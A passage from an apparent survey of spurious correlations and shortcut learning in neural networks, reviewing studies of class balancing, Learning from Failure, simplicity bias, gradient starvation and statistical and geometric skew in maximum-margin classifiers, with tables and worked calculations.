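| Spurious correlation | A value of b is much more likely once the label is known, even given u | Blond people are mostly women |
| Attribute imbalance | Within a class, one value of b is much more frequent than another | Both classes contain few men |
| Class imbalance | One label is much more frequent than another | Few people are blond |
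| Attribute generalisation | A value of b never occurs | No photographs of children |

In the first three cases the test data don't have the unevenness, and in the fourth they include the missing value. Unlike feature correlation, attribute imbalance can occur when b and the class are independent. If men were 5% of the blond photographs and 5% of the others, sex would not predict hair colour, but a network would still have few photographs of men to learn from. The categories can overlap. Women outnumber men by 16 to 1 among CelebA's blond photographs, which seems to meet the condition for attribute imbalance too, but Yang and colleagues list the dataset only under spurious correlation and class imbalance.

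To compare datasets, they measure correlation by normalised mutual information, which is twice the mutual information divided by the sum of the two attributes' entropies. It runs from 0 for independence to 1 for perfect correlation. They measure class imbalance by the entropy of the labels divided by its maximum, so 1 means equal classes. From the counts above, CelebA has a normalised mutual information of about 0.11 and a normalised label entropy of about 0.61. Balancing its classes while keeping the odds ratio unchanged would raise the normalised mutual information to 0.20, so ranking datasets by this measure depends partly on their class balance.

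### A benchmark of twenty methods

Yang and colleagues then tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. The methods included standard training, several forms of class balancing, and others designed to raise worst-group accuracy. For each method they tried 16 random settings of the training options, chose the one that did best on validation data (examples held back for such choices), and repeated the training with three random seeds. They also varied whether bias labels were available for training, for validation, or for neither. In all, they trained more than 10,000 models.

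Without bias labels, the methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy over standard training on datasets dominated by spurious correlation or class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance, and with unseen attribute values they tended to do worse than standard training.

In a further experiment to find where the gains come from, the researchers split each network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which predicts the label from those numbers. Balancing the data for the final classifier alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 percentage points under spurious correlation and 11.9 points under class imbalance, but did not raise it under attribute imbalance. Balancing the data for the feature extractor changed little in the first two cases and raised accuracy by 1.1 points in the third. Under spurious correlation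 and class imbalance, standard training therefore seems to produce usable features, and most of the problem seems to be in how the final classifier combines them.

On CelebA, standard training reached 57.6% accuracy on the worst group. Upsampling the rare class raised this to 74.1%, and upweighting it raised it to 69.6%. These gains are large given that neither method uses sex labels or changes p(b|u). The evidence thresholds above suggest that this is because the rarity of blond hair, as well as their sex, lowers accuracy on blond men.

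The same overlap makes the benchmark's finding on spurious correlation harder to interpret. Three of the four datasets that Yang and colleagues list under that shift also have class imbalance. The exception is MetaShift, a set of photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Standard training reached 82.1% on MetaShift, compared with 81.0% for upsampling, 83.1% for upweighting and 85.1% for the best method. One dataset with a high starting point is weak evidence, but these results don't suggest that class balancing helps much against a correlation when there is no class imbalance.

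### Choosing a model without bias labels

Developers also need a criterion for choosing training options and deciding when to stop training. The natural criterion, worst-group accuracy, requires bias labels for the validation data. Yang and colleagues compared criteria that use only class labels with an ideal choice based on worst-group accuracy. Across six datasets, stopping when accuracy on the worst class peaked left worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the ideal on average, while stopping when overall accuracy peaked left it 15.0 points below. On CelebA the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

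The worst-class criterion works surprisingly well, given that accuracy on a class barely reflects accuracy on a small group within it. CelebA's validation set contains 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men, so a 20-point fall in accuracy on blond men would lower accuracy on the blond class by only 1.2 points. The criterion probably works because a model that rarely predicts "blond" misclassifies both blond women and blond men. It therefore detects the effect of class imbalance, and the rare group benefits. The MetaShift results fit this explanation. Class imbalance was not a problem there, and the worst-class criterion had almost no advantage, losing 1.5 points compared with 1.9 for overall accuracy.

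### When class balancing lowers worst-group accuracy

Class balancing can also do harm, depending on the method and the dataset. Idrissi and colleagues compared two balancing methods against standard training on CelebA, MultiNLI, Waterbirds and CivilComments. The task in Waterbirds is to tell land birds from water birds in images that paste the birds onto land or water backgrounds. CivilComments consists of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the non-class attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

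| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Upsampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Subsetting | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |

Subsetting did worse than standard training on three of the four datasets. On MultiNLI the loss was 2.7 points, but the classes there are already almost equal, so subsetting removes only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs, which can hardly explain the loss. Since a difference of that size can arise for other reasons, the loss of 3.1 points on Waterbirds is weak evidence on its own. The loss on CivilComments is much larger, at 10.1 points, and subsetting discards about 208,000 of the 269,000 comments there.

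Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random removal may leave too few examples of the worst group. LaBonte and colleagues explain more specifically that subsetting, which cuts the larger class to the size of the smaller one, does harm when the larger class contains a small group. In Waterbirds, the larger class is land birds, and subsetting reduces the number shown on water from 184 to about 56. In CelebA, the larger class is non-blond people, with nearly equal numbers of women and men. Subsetting keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It was the best of the balancing methods they tried on this dataset.

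Upsampling and upweighting have a different weakness, which appears when training runs long. LaBonte and colleagues trained networks to completion, which on CelebA meant about three times as long as usual. With both methods, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments eventually collapsed to no better than without balancing. They believe the networks overfit to the small group within the smaller class, since upsampling repeats each photograph of a blond man far more often than each photograph of a non-blond person. A network can memorise 1,387 faces without learning to recognise blond hair on other men. Idrissi and colleagues also saw worst-group accuracy peak early and then decline with upsampling. They avoided most of the damage by using validation data with bias labels to choose the stopping point and other settings. This probably also explains much of the gap between their 79.7%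 for standard training on CelebA and the benchmark's 57.6%.

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise: remove only part of the larger class, then upsample the smaller one until the classes are balanced. This did better than all three standard methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The best results came from reducing the class ratio to 2 to 1 on Waterbirds and 3 to 1 on CivilComments before upsampling. On CelebA, subsetting remained ahead, at 74.1%. On all three datasets, choosing the method with the highest worst-class accuracy gave the same choice as using worst-group accuracy.

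These results suggest that class balancing raises worst-group accuracy to the extent that it happens to make the groups more even. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a method that trains a network in the standard way, then replaces its last layer with one trained on held-out data. The method can improve worst-group accuracy even without bias labels. They first suspected that it worked because the network had not already fitted the held-out examples, but their experiments did not support this. Retraining did not improve on standard training when the groups in the held-out data were as uneven as in the training data, but it improved results greatly when they were more even. They conclude that the class-balanced version works mainly by implicitly balancing the groups. They also note that groups within each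 class often remain uneven after class balancing, as in CelebA, where blond men are still a minority of the blond class. *AIA$^{2}$* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that correct class imbalance across a whole dataset without modelling the hidden subgroups.

### Can class imbalance create reliance?

So far this section has treated the two biases as separate properties of the data that happen to harm the same people. Hackstein and Bender (2025) argue in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* that a rare class can itself lead a network to rely on an irrelevant attribute. If an attribute has two equally likely values and is independent of the class, all n examples of the rare class share the same value with probability 2^(1−n), because the first example sets the value and each of the others matches it with probability one half. The probability is 1 for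 one example and 1/512 for ten. But an image has many attributes, and among 10,000 independent ones, about 20 would match in all ten examples.

Examples of the common class can expose such a coincidence, since about half of them will have the same value of the irrelevant attribute. Adding examples to the common class should therefore reduce reliance on that attribute at first, contrary to the usual advice on class imbalance.

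Hackstein and Bender tested the prediction on Camelyon17, a set of medical images from several hospitals. They took 100 images of the rare class, 90% from one hospital, and varied the number of images of the common class, of which 10% came from that hospital. Every training batch was balanced by class. Average accuracy over the four groups was lowest when the two classes had equal numbers of images, because that setting had the least data. Subsetting has the same drawback. Accuracy rose with a moderate surplus of the common class and dropped again when the surplus reached 30 to 1.

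The experiment supports the claim about additional data better than the claim about chance. The probability that a given irrelevant attribute matches in all 100 examples is about 10⁻³⁰. The researchers deliberately built the link with the hospital into the data. Such coincidences matter for classes with a handful of examples. In larger classes, a network would have to pick up weaker chance correlations, or real ones like the correlation between sex and hair colour.

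Hackstein and Bender's other experiments show how much error can remain after class balancing. In one, a classifier learned to detect smiles in CelebA photographs from 100 images of the rare class and 1,000 of the common one. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of the rare class that the model finds, was 77.2% with standard training and 77.6% with balanced batches. They then altered images until the classifier changed its answer, had a second classifier judge whether the class had really changed, and trained the first on the corrected labels. This raised the score to 89.6%. Part of the gain may come from the second classifier, which had learned from better data, so the experiment does not show how much of the remaining error was due to reliance on irrelevant attributes.

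## Digit and colour swapped: why an easily learned attribute takes over

Networks trained on coloured digits rely on colour to very different degrees even when the correlation between colour and digit is the same. To find out why, Nam and colleagues kept the correlation and swapped the roles of the two attributes. They first trained a network to recognise digits in images where 99% of the digits had their usual colour. Then they trained it to recognise the colours, which made the digit the non-class attribute.

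They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with each photograph altered by one of ten corruptions such as fog, snow or pixelation. A second version uses mainly noise and blur. The test images contained every combination of the two attributes equally often.

| Class attribute | Non-class attribute | Accuracy after training on correlated data | Accuracy after training on uncorrelated data |
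|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Object | Corruption, first version | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corruption, first version | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Object | Corruption, second version | 21.1% | 79.7% |
| Corruption, second version | Object | 98.6% | 99.8% |

The correlation lowered the digit classifier's accuracy by 46 points but barely affected the colour classifier's. The strength of the correlation cannot explain this difference, because colour predicts the digit 99% of the time and the digit predicts the colour equally often. Nam and colleagues call a correlation "malignant" if it lowers accuracy on uncorrelated test data and "benign" if it does not. They conclude that a correlation is malignant only when the non-class attribute is easier to learn than the class attribute.

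In a further experiment, they made the corruptions more severe while keeping the correlation at 99%. Accuracy on objects fell from 35.4% at the mildest level to 22.7% at the most severe. This fits their conclusion, but severe corruption also makes the objects harder to recognise, so the experiment changed the difficulty of both attributes. Changing the amount of random variation in the digits' colours made no difference, presumably because the colours were always easy to tell apart.

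### Why the loss rises before it falls

Nam and colleagues also tracked the loss separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting training images. When the network had to recognise digits, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first, and started to fall only when the network had nearly fitted the aligned images. When the network had to recognise colours, the two losses followed almost the same curve.

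An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1, so its cross-entropy loss is about 2.30 on every image. As the network learns which digit usually goes with each colour, it gives that digit a higher probability. This raises the loss on conflicting images, where that digit is wrong. The best classifier that uses only colour gives the usual digit a probability of 0.99 and each of the others about 0.0011, so its loss is 0.01 on an aligned image and 6.8 on a conflicting one.

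The later fall has a similar explanation. Each image pushes up the score of its correct class in proportion to the difference between one and the probability the class already has. At the start this difference is 0.9 for every image, so the aligned images supply 99% of the total push. For the best colour-only classifier, the difference is 0.01 for an aligned image and almost 1 for a conflicting one. There are 99 times as many aligned images, so the two totals are about equal and the colour rule stops changing. The network can then reduce the loss further only by using something other than colour, such as the digit's shape or memorised details of individual images. The trained network classified 44.8% of new conflicting images correctly, so it had learned shape to some extent.

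### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues based a training method, Learning from Failure, on these curves. It trains two networks at once and needs no bias labels. One network is deliberately biased, and the other learns mainly from the images the biased one gets wrong.

The biased network minimises generalised cross-entropy loss. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, this loss is

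(1 − p^q)/q

where q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p. Nam and colleagues used q = 0.7. The gradient of this loss equals the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by p^q, so images that the network already classifies well have more influence and images that it gets wrong have less. For the colour-only classifier above, the factor is 0.99 for an aligned image and 0.009 for a conflicting one. The conflicting images therefore lose almost all of their influence, and the network continues to strengthen the colour rule instead of learning shape. This works only if the network learns colour first. At the start of training p is about 0.1 for every image, and the factor is the same for all of them.

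The second network minimises ordinary cross-entropy loss, with a weight on each image that measures its relative difficulty:

W = (loss of the biased network) / (loss of the biased network + loss of the second network)

Both losses are cross-entropy. Suppose the biased network gives the correct digit in a conflicting image a probability of 0.01, and the second network gives it 0.5. The losses are 4.61 and 0.69, so the image's weight is 4.61/(4.61 + 0.69) ≈ 0.87. If the biased network gives the correct digit in an aligned image a probability of 0.99, and the second network again gives 0.5, the weight is about 0.014. With these weights, the conflicting images make up 38% of the total weight instead of 1%.

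The method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on coloured digits with a 99% correlation, and from 22.7% to 41.4% on the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10. This recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the correlation on the digits and about a third on Corrupted CIFAR-10. On CelebA, with hair colour as the class, it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting examples from 52.5% to 81.2%.

The method depends on the generalised loss. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy on the digits was 49.9%, no better than with standard training. A network trained that way eventually fits the conflicting images too, so its loss no longer identifies them.

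A high loss in the biased network can have other causes. A mislabelled image would also receive a large weight, and if the class attribute were easier to learn than the non-class attribute, images that are difficult for some other reason would receive the large weights. Do and colleagues later also used a deliberately biased classifier, to estimate inverse-probability weights.

### Predictivity and availability

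Nam and colleagues infer from the outcome of training that colour is easier to learn, so ease of learning needs an independent measure before it can explain that outcome. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish an attribute's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In the swap experiment, shape is more predictive (100% against 99%) and colour seems to be more available.

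To vary predictivity and availability separately, they generated each example from two hidden numbers, one for each attribute. The sign of the class attribute's number matched the label in 90% of examples, and the sign of the other number matched it in at most 90%. They multiplied each number by a chosen factor and combined the results into the 100 values that the network received as input. A larger factor makes an attribute more available without changing its predictivity. Even the ideal classifier used the non-class attribute to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did.

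When the attributes were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on that attribute even if it was less predictive. The excess reliance increased with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape encoded one of the two numbers. Hermann and colleagues varied availability by changing the size of the shapes. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, relied too much on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. This may be one reason networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

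Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for simplified two-layer networks. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the attribute with the larger product aμ has more influence, where a is the attribute's scaling factor and μ is its average distance from zero within a class. μ increases with predictivity, and in their experiments it is 1.28 for a predictivity of 90% and 1.04 for 85%. By this rule, the less predictive attribute would have more influence once its scaling factor was about 1.24 times as large as the other's. The rule relies on several approximations, including little variation within each class, and it predicts which attribute has more influence but not how much more.

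In the same analysis, availability had no effect on linear networks. That does not hold for all linear classifiers. Puli and colleagues found that some are biased towards a large-scale attribute, and explained this bias by margins.

### Simplicity bias

An attribute's availability also depends on how complicated a rule the network needs to predict the class from it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define an attribute's simplicity as the minimum number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that attribute allows. A linear attribute needs only one piece, which is a single cut-off. In a "slab" attribute, the classes alternate along the scale, so separating five slabs takes four pieces.

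In one experiment, researchers trained networks on examples with one linear attribute and 49 five-slab attributes, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They then measured the networks' reliance on an attribute by replacing its values with values from randomly chosen examples. Randomising the linear attribute reduced accuracy to chance. Randomising all 49 slab attributes had no effect on accuracy and almost no effect on confidence. The same networks could learn the slab attributes, and reached 100% accuracy when the linear attribute was missing.

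Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Images in one class showed a zero and a car, and images in the other showed a one and a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In these two experiments the simple attribute was always right, so the networks did not need any other. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear attribute predict the label only 95% of the time and combined it with seven-slab attributes that were always right. The networks still relied only on the linear attribute. They scored 94% to 95% on new examples from the same distribution and 98% or more on the training examples, so they had memorised most of the exceptions. Relying on the linear attribute lowered accuracy here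 even though the correlation was the same in the new examples as in training. Adjusting the learning rate and other training settings did not help.

These results come from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on partly synthetic datasets because features had no general, rigorous definition. The bias is not always extreme. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the slabs completely, but those that Nam and colleagues trained on coloured digits learned something about shape.

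### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proposes a measure of availability that also works for photographs. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which for a network with one output is a table with a row and a column for every training example. Each entry shows how a small training step on one example changes the network's output for another. For example, the entry for two red digits is large if the parameters that respond to red strongly affect the output for both.

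The kernel determines what the network learns first. Any pattern of errors across the training set is a sum of basic patterns called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. In a very wide network trained with squared-error loss, the error in each basic pattern shrinks independently, in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, 63% of the error in the slower pattern remains when the error in the faster one has fallen to 1% of its starting value. An eigenfunction is the equivalent of an eigenvector for all possible inputs, not only the training examples.

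Lim and colleagues analysed a linear network on data that form clusters, with most examples in bias-aligned clusters. Directions that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. These directions also keep more influence after training has finished. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of a cluster has the size

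πm/(V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that two aligned clusters each hold 47.5% of the examples, two conflicting clusters each hold 2.5%, and m is 1. If V is 1, the weight for an aligned cluster is about 13 times the weight for a conflicting one. If V is 0.01, it is only 1.4 times as large, and if V is zero the weights are equal. Rare examples therefore have little influence on the final classifier mainly when examples within a cluster differ a lot. This result describes the best linear solution under squared-error loss, so it does not depend on the network being very wide.

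For other networks, Lim and colleagues define the availability of a set of labels as how closely it matches the patterns with large eigenvalues. In a two-class Colored MNIST, colour labels had higher availability than the true labels. Strengthening the correlation between the two sets of labels raised the availability of the colour labels. Hermann and colleagues could set predictivity and availability independently, but by Lim and colleagues' measure, a stronger correlation increases both.

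Availability also depends on what the network has already learned. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats in photographs where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. When training started from random parameters, the network relied on the animal's colour. A network first trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes dogs and cats, relied more on the animal itself, and the true labels were more available to it than colour was.

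Availability does not always predict what a network will rely on. When Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds, an untrained network initially classified every bird as a land bird, the more common class. Labels based on the background had lower availability than the true labels throughout, yet the final predictions matched the background more closely. For their main tests on photographs, they also chose the shortcut labels by looking at trained networks' predictions, so the close match between the two is not independent evidence.

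### Why the digit does not displace the colour later

Learning colour first would do little harm if the network then learned shape and stopped using colour. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why networks fail to learn a more predictive class attribute later. The cluster analysis partly explains this failure for squared-error loss, but most classifiers use cross-entropy.

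Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) had already proposed an explanation, in *Gradient Starvation*, for networks trained with cross-entropy. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Once a network classifies an example correctly with high confidence, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient. With two classes, its contribution is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the label (+1 or −1) times the network's output. This is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0, and 0.0067 when m reaches 5. Once the network confidently classifies an aligned image by its colour, that image therefore has almost no further effect on training, even though it also shows the digit's shape.

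Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to learning from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that has learned to follow the arrows has no error left to correct, so it does not learn chess from the games. The coloured digits differ in that the few conflicting images still produce a large gradient, but the network can fit these images by memorising them.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane from two curved, interlocking classes. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the classes slightly apart, just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimisation methods and standard ways of preventing overfitting did not change this.

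They also formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a linearised network with two classes and two features of unequal strength that are slightly coupled, so that learning one affects the other. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" in this theory combines predictivity and availability, so the theory cannot show which of the two is responsible for the starvation.

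The theory led to a remedy called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of the network's output. On the two-class Colored MNIST with noisy labels, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% reached by a network trained on greyscale images. The network still learned colour but made less confident predictions from it, so shape could outweigh colour when the two disagreed. Training accuracy fell from 91.1% to 70.0%, as expected on this dataset when a network relies less on colour. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test data to choose the settings for every method they compared.

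On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. For this task, Pezeshki and colleagues used a different form of the penalty, with separate settings for blond and non-blond people, so some of the gain may come from correcting the class imbalance.

Puli and colleagues question whether starvation explains why the penalty works. The proof requires the network's internal representations of different examples to be almost unrelated. They constructed a linear task that violates this condition because many pairs of examples are strongly related, and the penalty still removed the reliance on the easily learned attribute. They attribute its success to more even margins.

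Lim and colleagues show that this explanation is also incomplete. In their linear analysis, a very strong penalty moves the solution towards the squared-error solution, in which larger clusters still have too much influence. In their experiments on the two-class Colored MNIST, networks trained with cross-entropy, squared error or spectral decoupling all reached about 92% test accuracy, while the same kind of network reached more than 98% on the original digits.

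## Linear classifiers that use the attribute although the class attribute suffices

In the experiments on simplicity bias, using the class attribute required a more complicated rule than using the non-class attribute b. In the noisy version of Colored MNIST, the class attribute did not fully determine the label. Either condition could explain why a classifier uses b. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks where neither condition holds. In these tasks, the class attribute determines the label, a linear classifier can separate the classes by it, and b agrees with the label only most of the time. Classifiers trained in the standard way still rely on b.

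Nagarajan and colleagues also ruled out several other causes. In their tasks, b takes only two values, has its own input coordinate, and gives no information about u once the label is known. The distribution of u is the same in training and in use. The restriction to a single two-valued attribute matters because many weak cues can add up to a strong one. In a side experiment, they added a channel to MNIST digits in which each pixel matched the label in only 55% or 60% of the training images. The sum of the pixels nevertheless separated the classes, and accuracy fell to 0% when every pixel contradicted the label.

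### Four points

The simplest such task has two inputs. The class attribute u equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The non-class attribute b equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The four possible examples are like cows and camels on grass and sand. A linear classifier multiplies u by a weight w_u and b by a weight w_b, adds the results, and predicts the sign of the sum. The margin (the label times this sum) is w_u + w_b for a bias-aligned example and w_u − w_b for a bias-conflicting one.

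The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Here both w_u + w_b and w_u − w_b must be at least 1, so the norm is smallest when w_u = 1 and w_b = 0. The correlation has no effect on this solution, because one conflicting example imposes the same constraint as a thousand.

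Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy loss makes the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. In the four-point dataset, standard training should therefore eventually produce a classifier that ignores b, however strong the correlation is. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two reasons why this does not happen in practice, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

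### Statistical skew

Training approaches the maximum-margin classifier very slowly and stops after a finite time. When all weights are zero, every example influences the gradient equally, so the first step changes w_u in proportion to 1 and w_b in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With 90% of the examples aligned, this step gives b 0.8 times as much weight as u.

Nagarajan and colleagues solve the rest of the training exactly for exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves much like cross-entropy. If t is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by a very small step size), then

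w_u + w_b = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_u − w_b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The table gives the ratio w_b/w_u that follows from these formulas.

| Training time t | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The weight on b rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.9, and never falls. The ratio shrinks only because w_u keeps growing, but only like ln t, because the gradient fades as the margins increase. Training a thousand times longer, from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000, only about halves the ratio. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for all their tasks in which u has the same distribution in aligned and conflicting examples. In these tasks, the contribution of b relative to that of u decays like 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that is zero at p = 0.5 and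 increases with p.

In the four-point dataset, this reliance causes no errors by itself, because the margin of a conflicting example, w_u − w_b, is positive from the first step on. With p = 0.9 and t = 1,000, errors would appear if b became about six times as large in use as it was in training.

To test for statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed data without geometric skew. They took 30,000 MNIST images, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and made two copies of each. A second channel, either all on or all off, agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. These 60,000 images formed the control set. They then duplicated the images whose second channel agreed with the label until these outnumbered the conflicting ones by 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000. Duplicates add no new points, so any boundary separates both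 sets equally well. Even so, a network trained on the larger set lost more accuracy than one trained on the control set when the second channel changed in strength or in its relation to the label.

Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs, using coloured lines as the non-class attribute, and again found that the network relied more on this attribute after duplication. But the network trained on the control photographs, which had neither kind of skew, also reacted somewhat to changes in the lines. They suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

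### Geometric skew

In the four-point dataset, u has one value per class, so a large sample is no harder to separate than a small one. Images can be harder to separate as the sample grows. Nagarajan and colleagues converted MNIST digits into 50,000 random features, each a randomly weighted sum of pixels with negative sums set to zero. With these features, a linear classifier can separate the two classes of digits perfectly. When they fitted maximum-margin classifiers to samples of different sizes, the norm of the weights grew with the number of images. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult digits, but they do not derive the growth.

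The growth makes b useful. Let N_all be the norm a classifier needs to give every training example a margin of 1 using u alone, and N_min the norm it needs to do so for the conflicting examples only. Under a strong correlation there are few conflicting examples, so N_min is much smaller than N_all. If b is +1 or −1, a classifier can separate the data in two ways:

- It can use only u. The squared norm is then N_all².
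- It can set w_b = 1, which gives aligned examples a margin of 1 and conflicting ones a margin of −1. The weights on u must then raise the conflicting examples from −1 to 1 without making the aligned ones worse. This takes a norm of about 2N_min, so the total squared norm is about 1 + 4N_min².

For example, if N_all is 10 and N_min is 2, using only u gives 100, while combining the attributes gives 17. Combining them gives the smaller value whenever N_min is less than about half of N_all, unless both are very small.

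Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the weight that the maximum-margin classifier gives to b. Without some small correction terms, they are

1 − 2√(N_min/N_all) ≤ w_b ≤ N_all/N_min − 1

If N_min is 1% of N_all, then w_b is at least 0.8. Reversing b lowers an example's margin by 2w_b, which is at least 1.6, so an example with a margin of 1 ends up at −0.6 or lower, on the wrong side of the boundary. If N_min is 90% of N_all, w_b is at most 0.11 and reversing b has little effect on the margin. The bounds are loose between these extremes, and at 25% they allow any weight from 0 to 3.

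To test this account, they added a two-valued b to the random features of the digits. In the test data, b always contradicted the label. The accuracy of the maximum-margin classifier fell steadily as p in the training data rose from 0.5 to 1.

They also give an example with tabular data, classifying people by obesity from their height, weight and habits. The non-class attribute was whether a person mainly used public transport, which had almost no correlation with the label in the original data. A maximum-margin classifier trained on that data gave the attribute almost no weight and classified everyone in the test set correctly. Nagarajan and colleagues then selected a training set of 581 aligned people and 10 conflicting ones. A classifier trained on this set was right for 99.5% of aligned people in the test set and 57.2% of conflicting people. They confirmed that the norm needed to classify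 by the other inputs grew with the number of people.

Geometric skew can even arise from an attribute that is independent of the label. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs at random, making 99.9% of them bluish and the rest greenish. When all the test photographs were greenish, the accuracy of a ResNet fell by at least 20 percentage points. Subtracting the green channel from the blue channel gave a positive image of the animal in bluish photographs and a negative image in greenish ones. A classifier that used this difference was right about nearly all the training photographs. Under Yang and colleagues' scheme, the dataset has attribute imbalance and no spurious correlation, yet it contains a hidden attribute that correlates with the label.

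### Fitting the exceptions with noise

Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the label itself, which served as the class attribute. Another was a non-class attribute that matched the label in 90% of the training examples and was multiplied by 10. The other 298 were random numbers from a normal distribution, unrelated to the label. The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,000 new examples in which the non-class attribute matched the label only 10% of the time.

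A classifier that used only the first of these inputs would classify every example correctly. After 50,000 passes through the data, the trained classifier had 100% accuracy and a loss of about 10⁻⁹ on the training set, so the optimisation had succeeded. However, its test accuracy was below 40%. It correctly classified about 90% of new aligned examples but about 30% of new conflicting ones.

The classifier used b for the aligned training examples and memorised the others by their random inputs. Puli and colleagues show how this is possible with an explicit construction. Take the random inputs of each conflicting example, multiply them by the example's label, and add up the results over all k conflicting examples. Use this sum, multiplied by a small number γ, as the weights on the random inputs. If there are d random inputs, the effects on the margins are as follows:

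- For a conflicting training example, its own random numbers meet themselves in the sum. Their squares add about γd to its margin. The other conflicting examples contribute a random amount, typically about γ√(kd) in either direction.
- For an aligned training example, only a random amount of about γ√(kd) remains.

The useful part grows as d, while the disturbance grows only as the square root of d. With enough random inputs, these weights therefore correct the exceptions and barely affect the aligned examples. They do not help with a new conflicting example, because its random numbers are not in the sum.

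This solution can have a much smaller norm than one that uses u. Because of the scale factor, a weight of only 0.1 on b gives a margin of 1, which contributes 0.01 to the squared norm. Using the d random inputs to raise the margins of the k conflicting examples from −1 to 1 adds about 4k/d. With 10 conflicting examples and 3,000 random inputs, the squared norm is about 0.02 before allowing for random variation, compared with 1 for u alone.

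Puli and colleagues' theorem covers any maximum-margin classifier trained on data of this kind. For a sufficiently large number of examples n, it has three conditions:

1. At most a tenth of the examples conflict.
2. The number of inputs is at least C₁k ln(3n), where C₁ is a constant.
3. The scale factor of b is larger than C₂ times the square root of the number of inputs divided by k, where C₂ is another constant.

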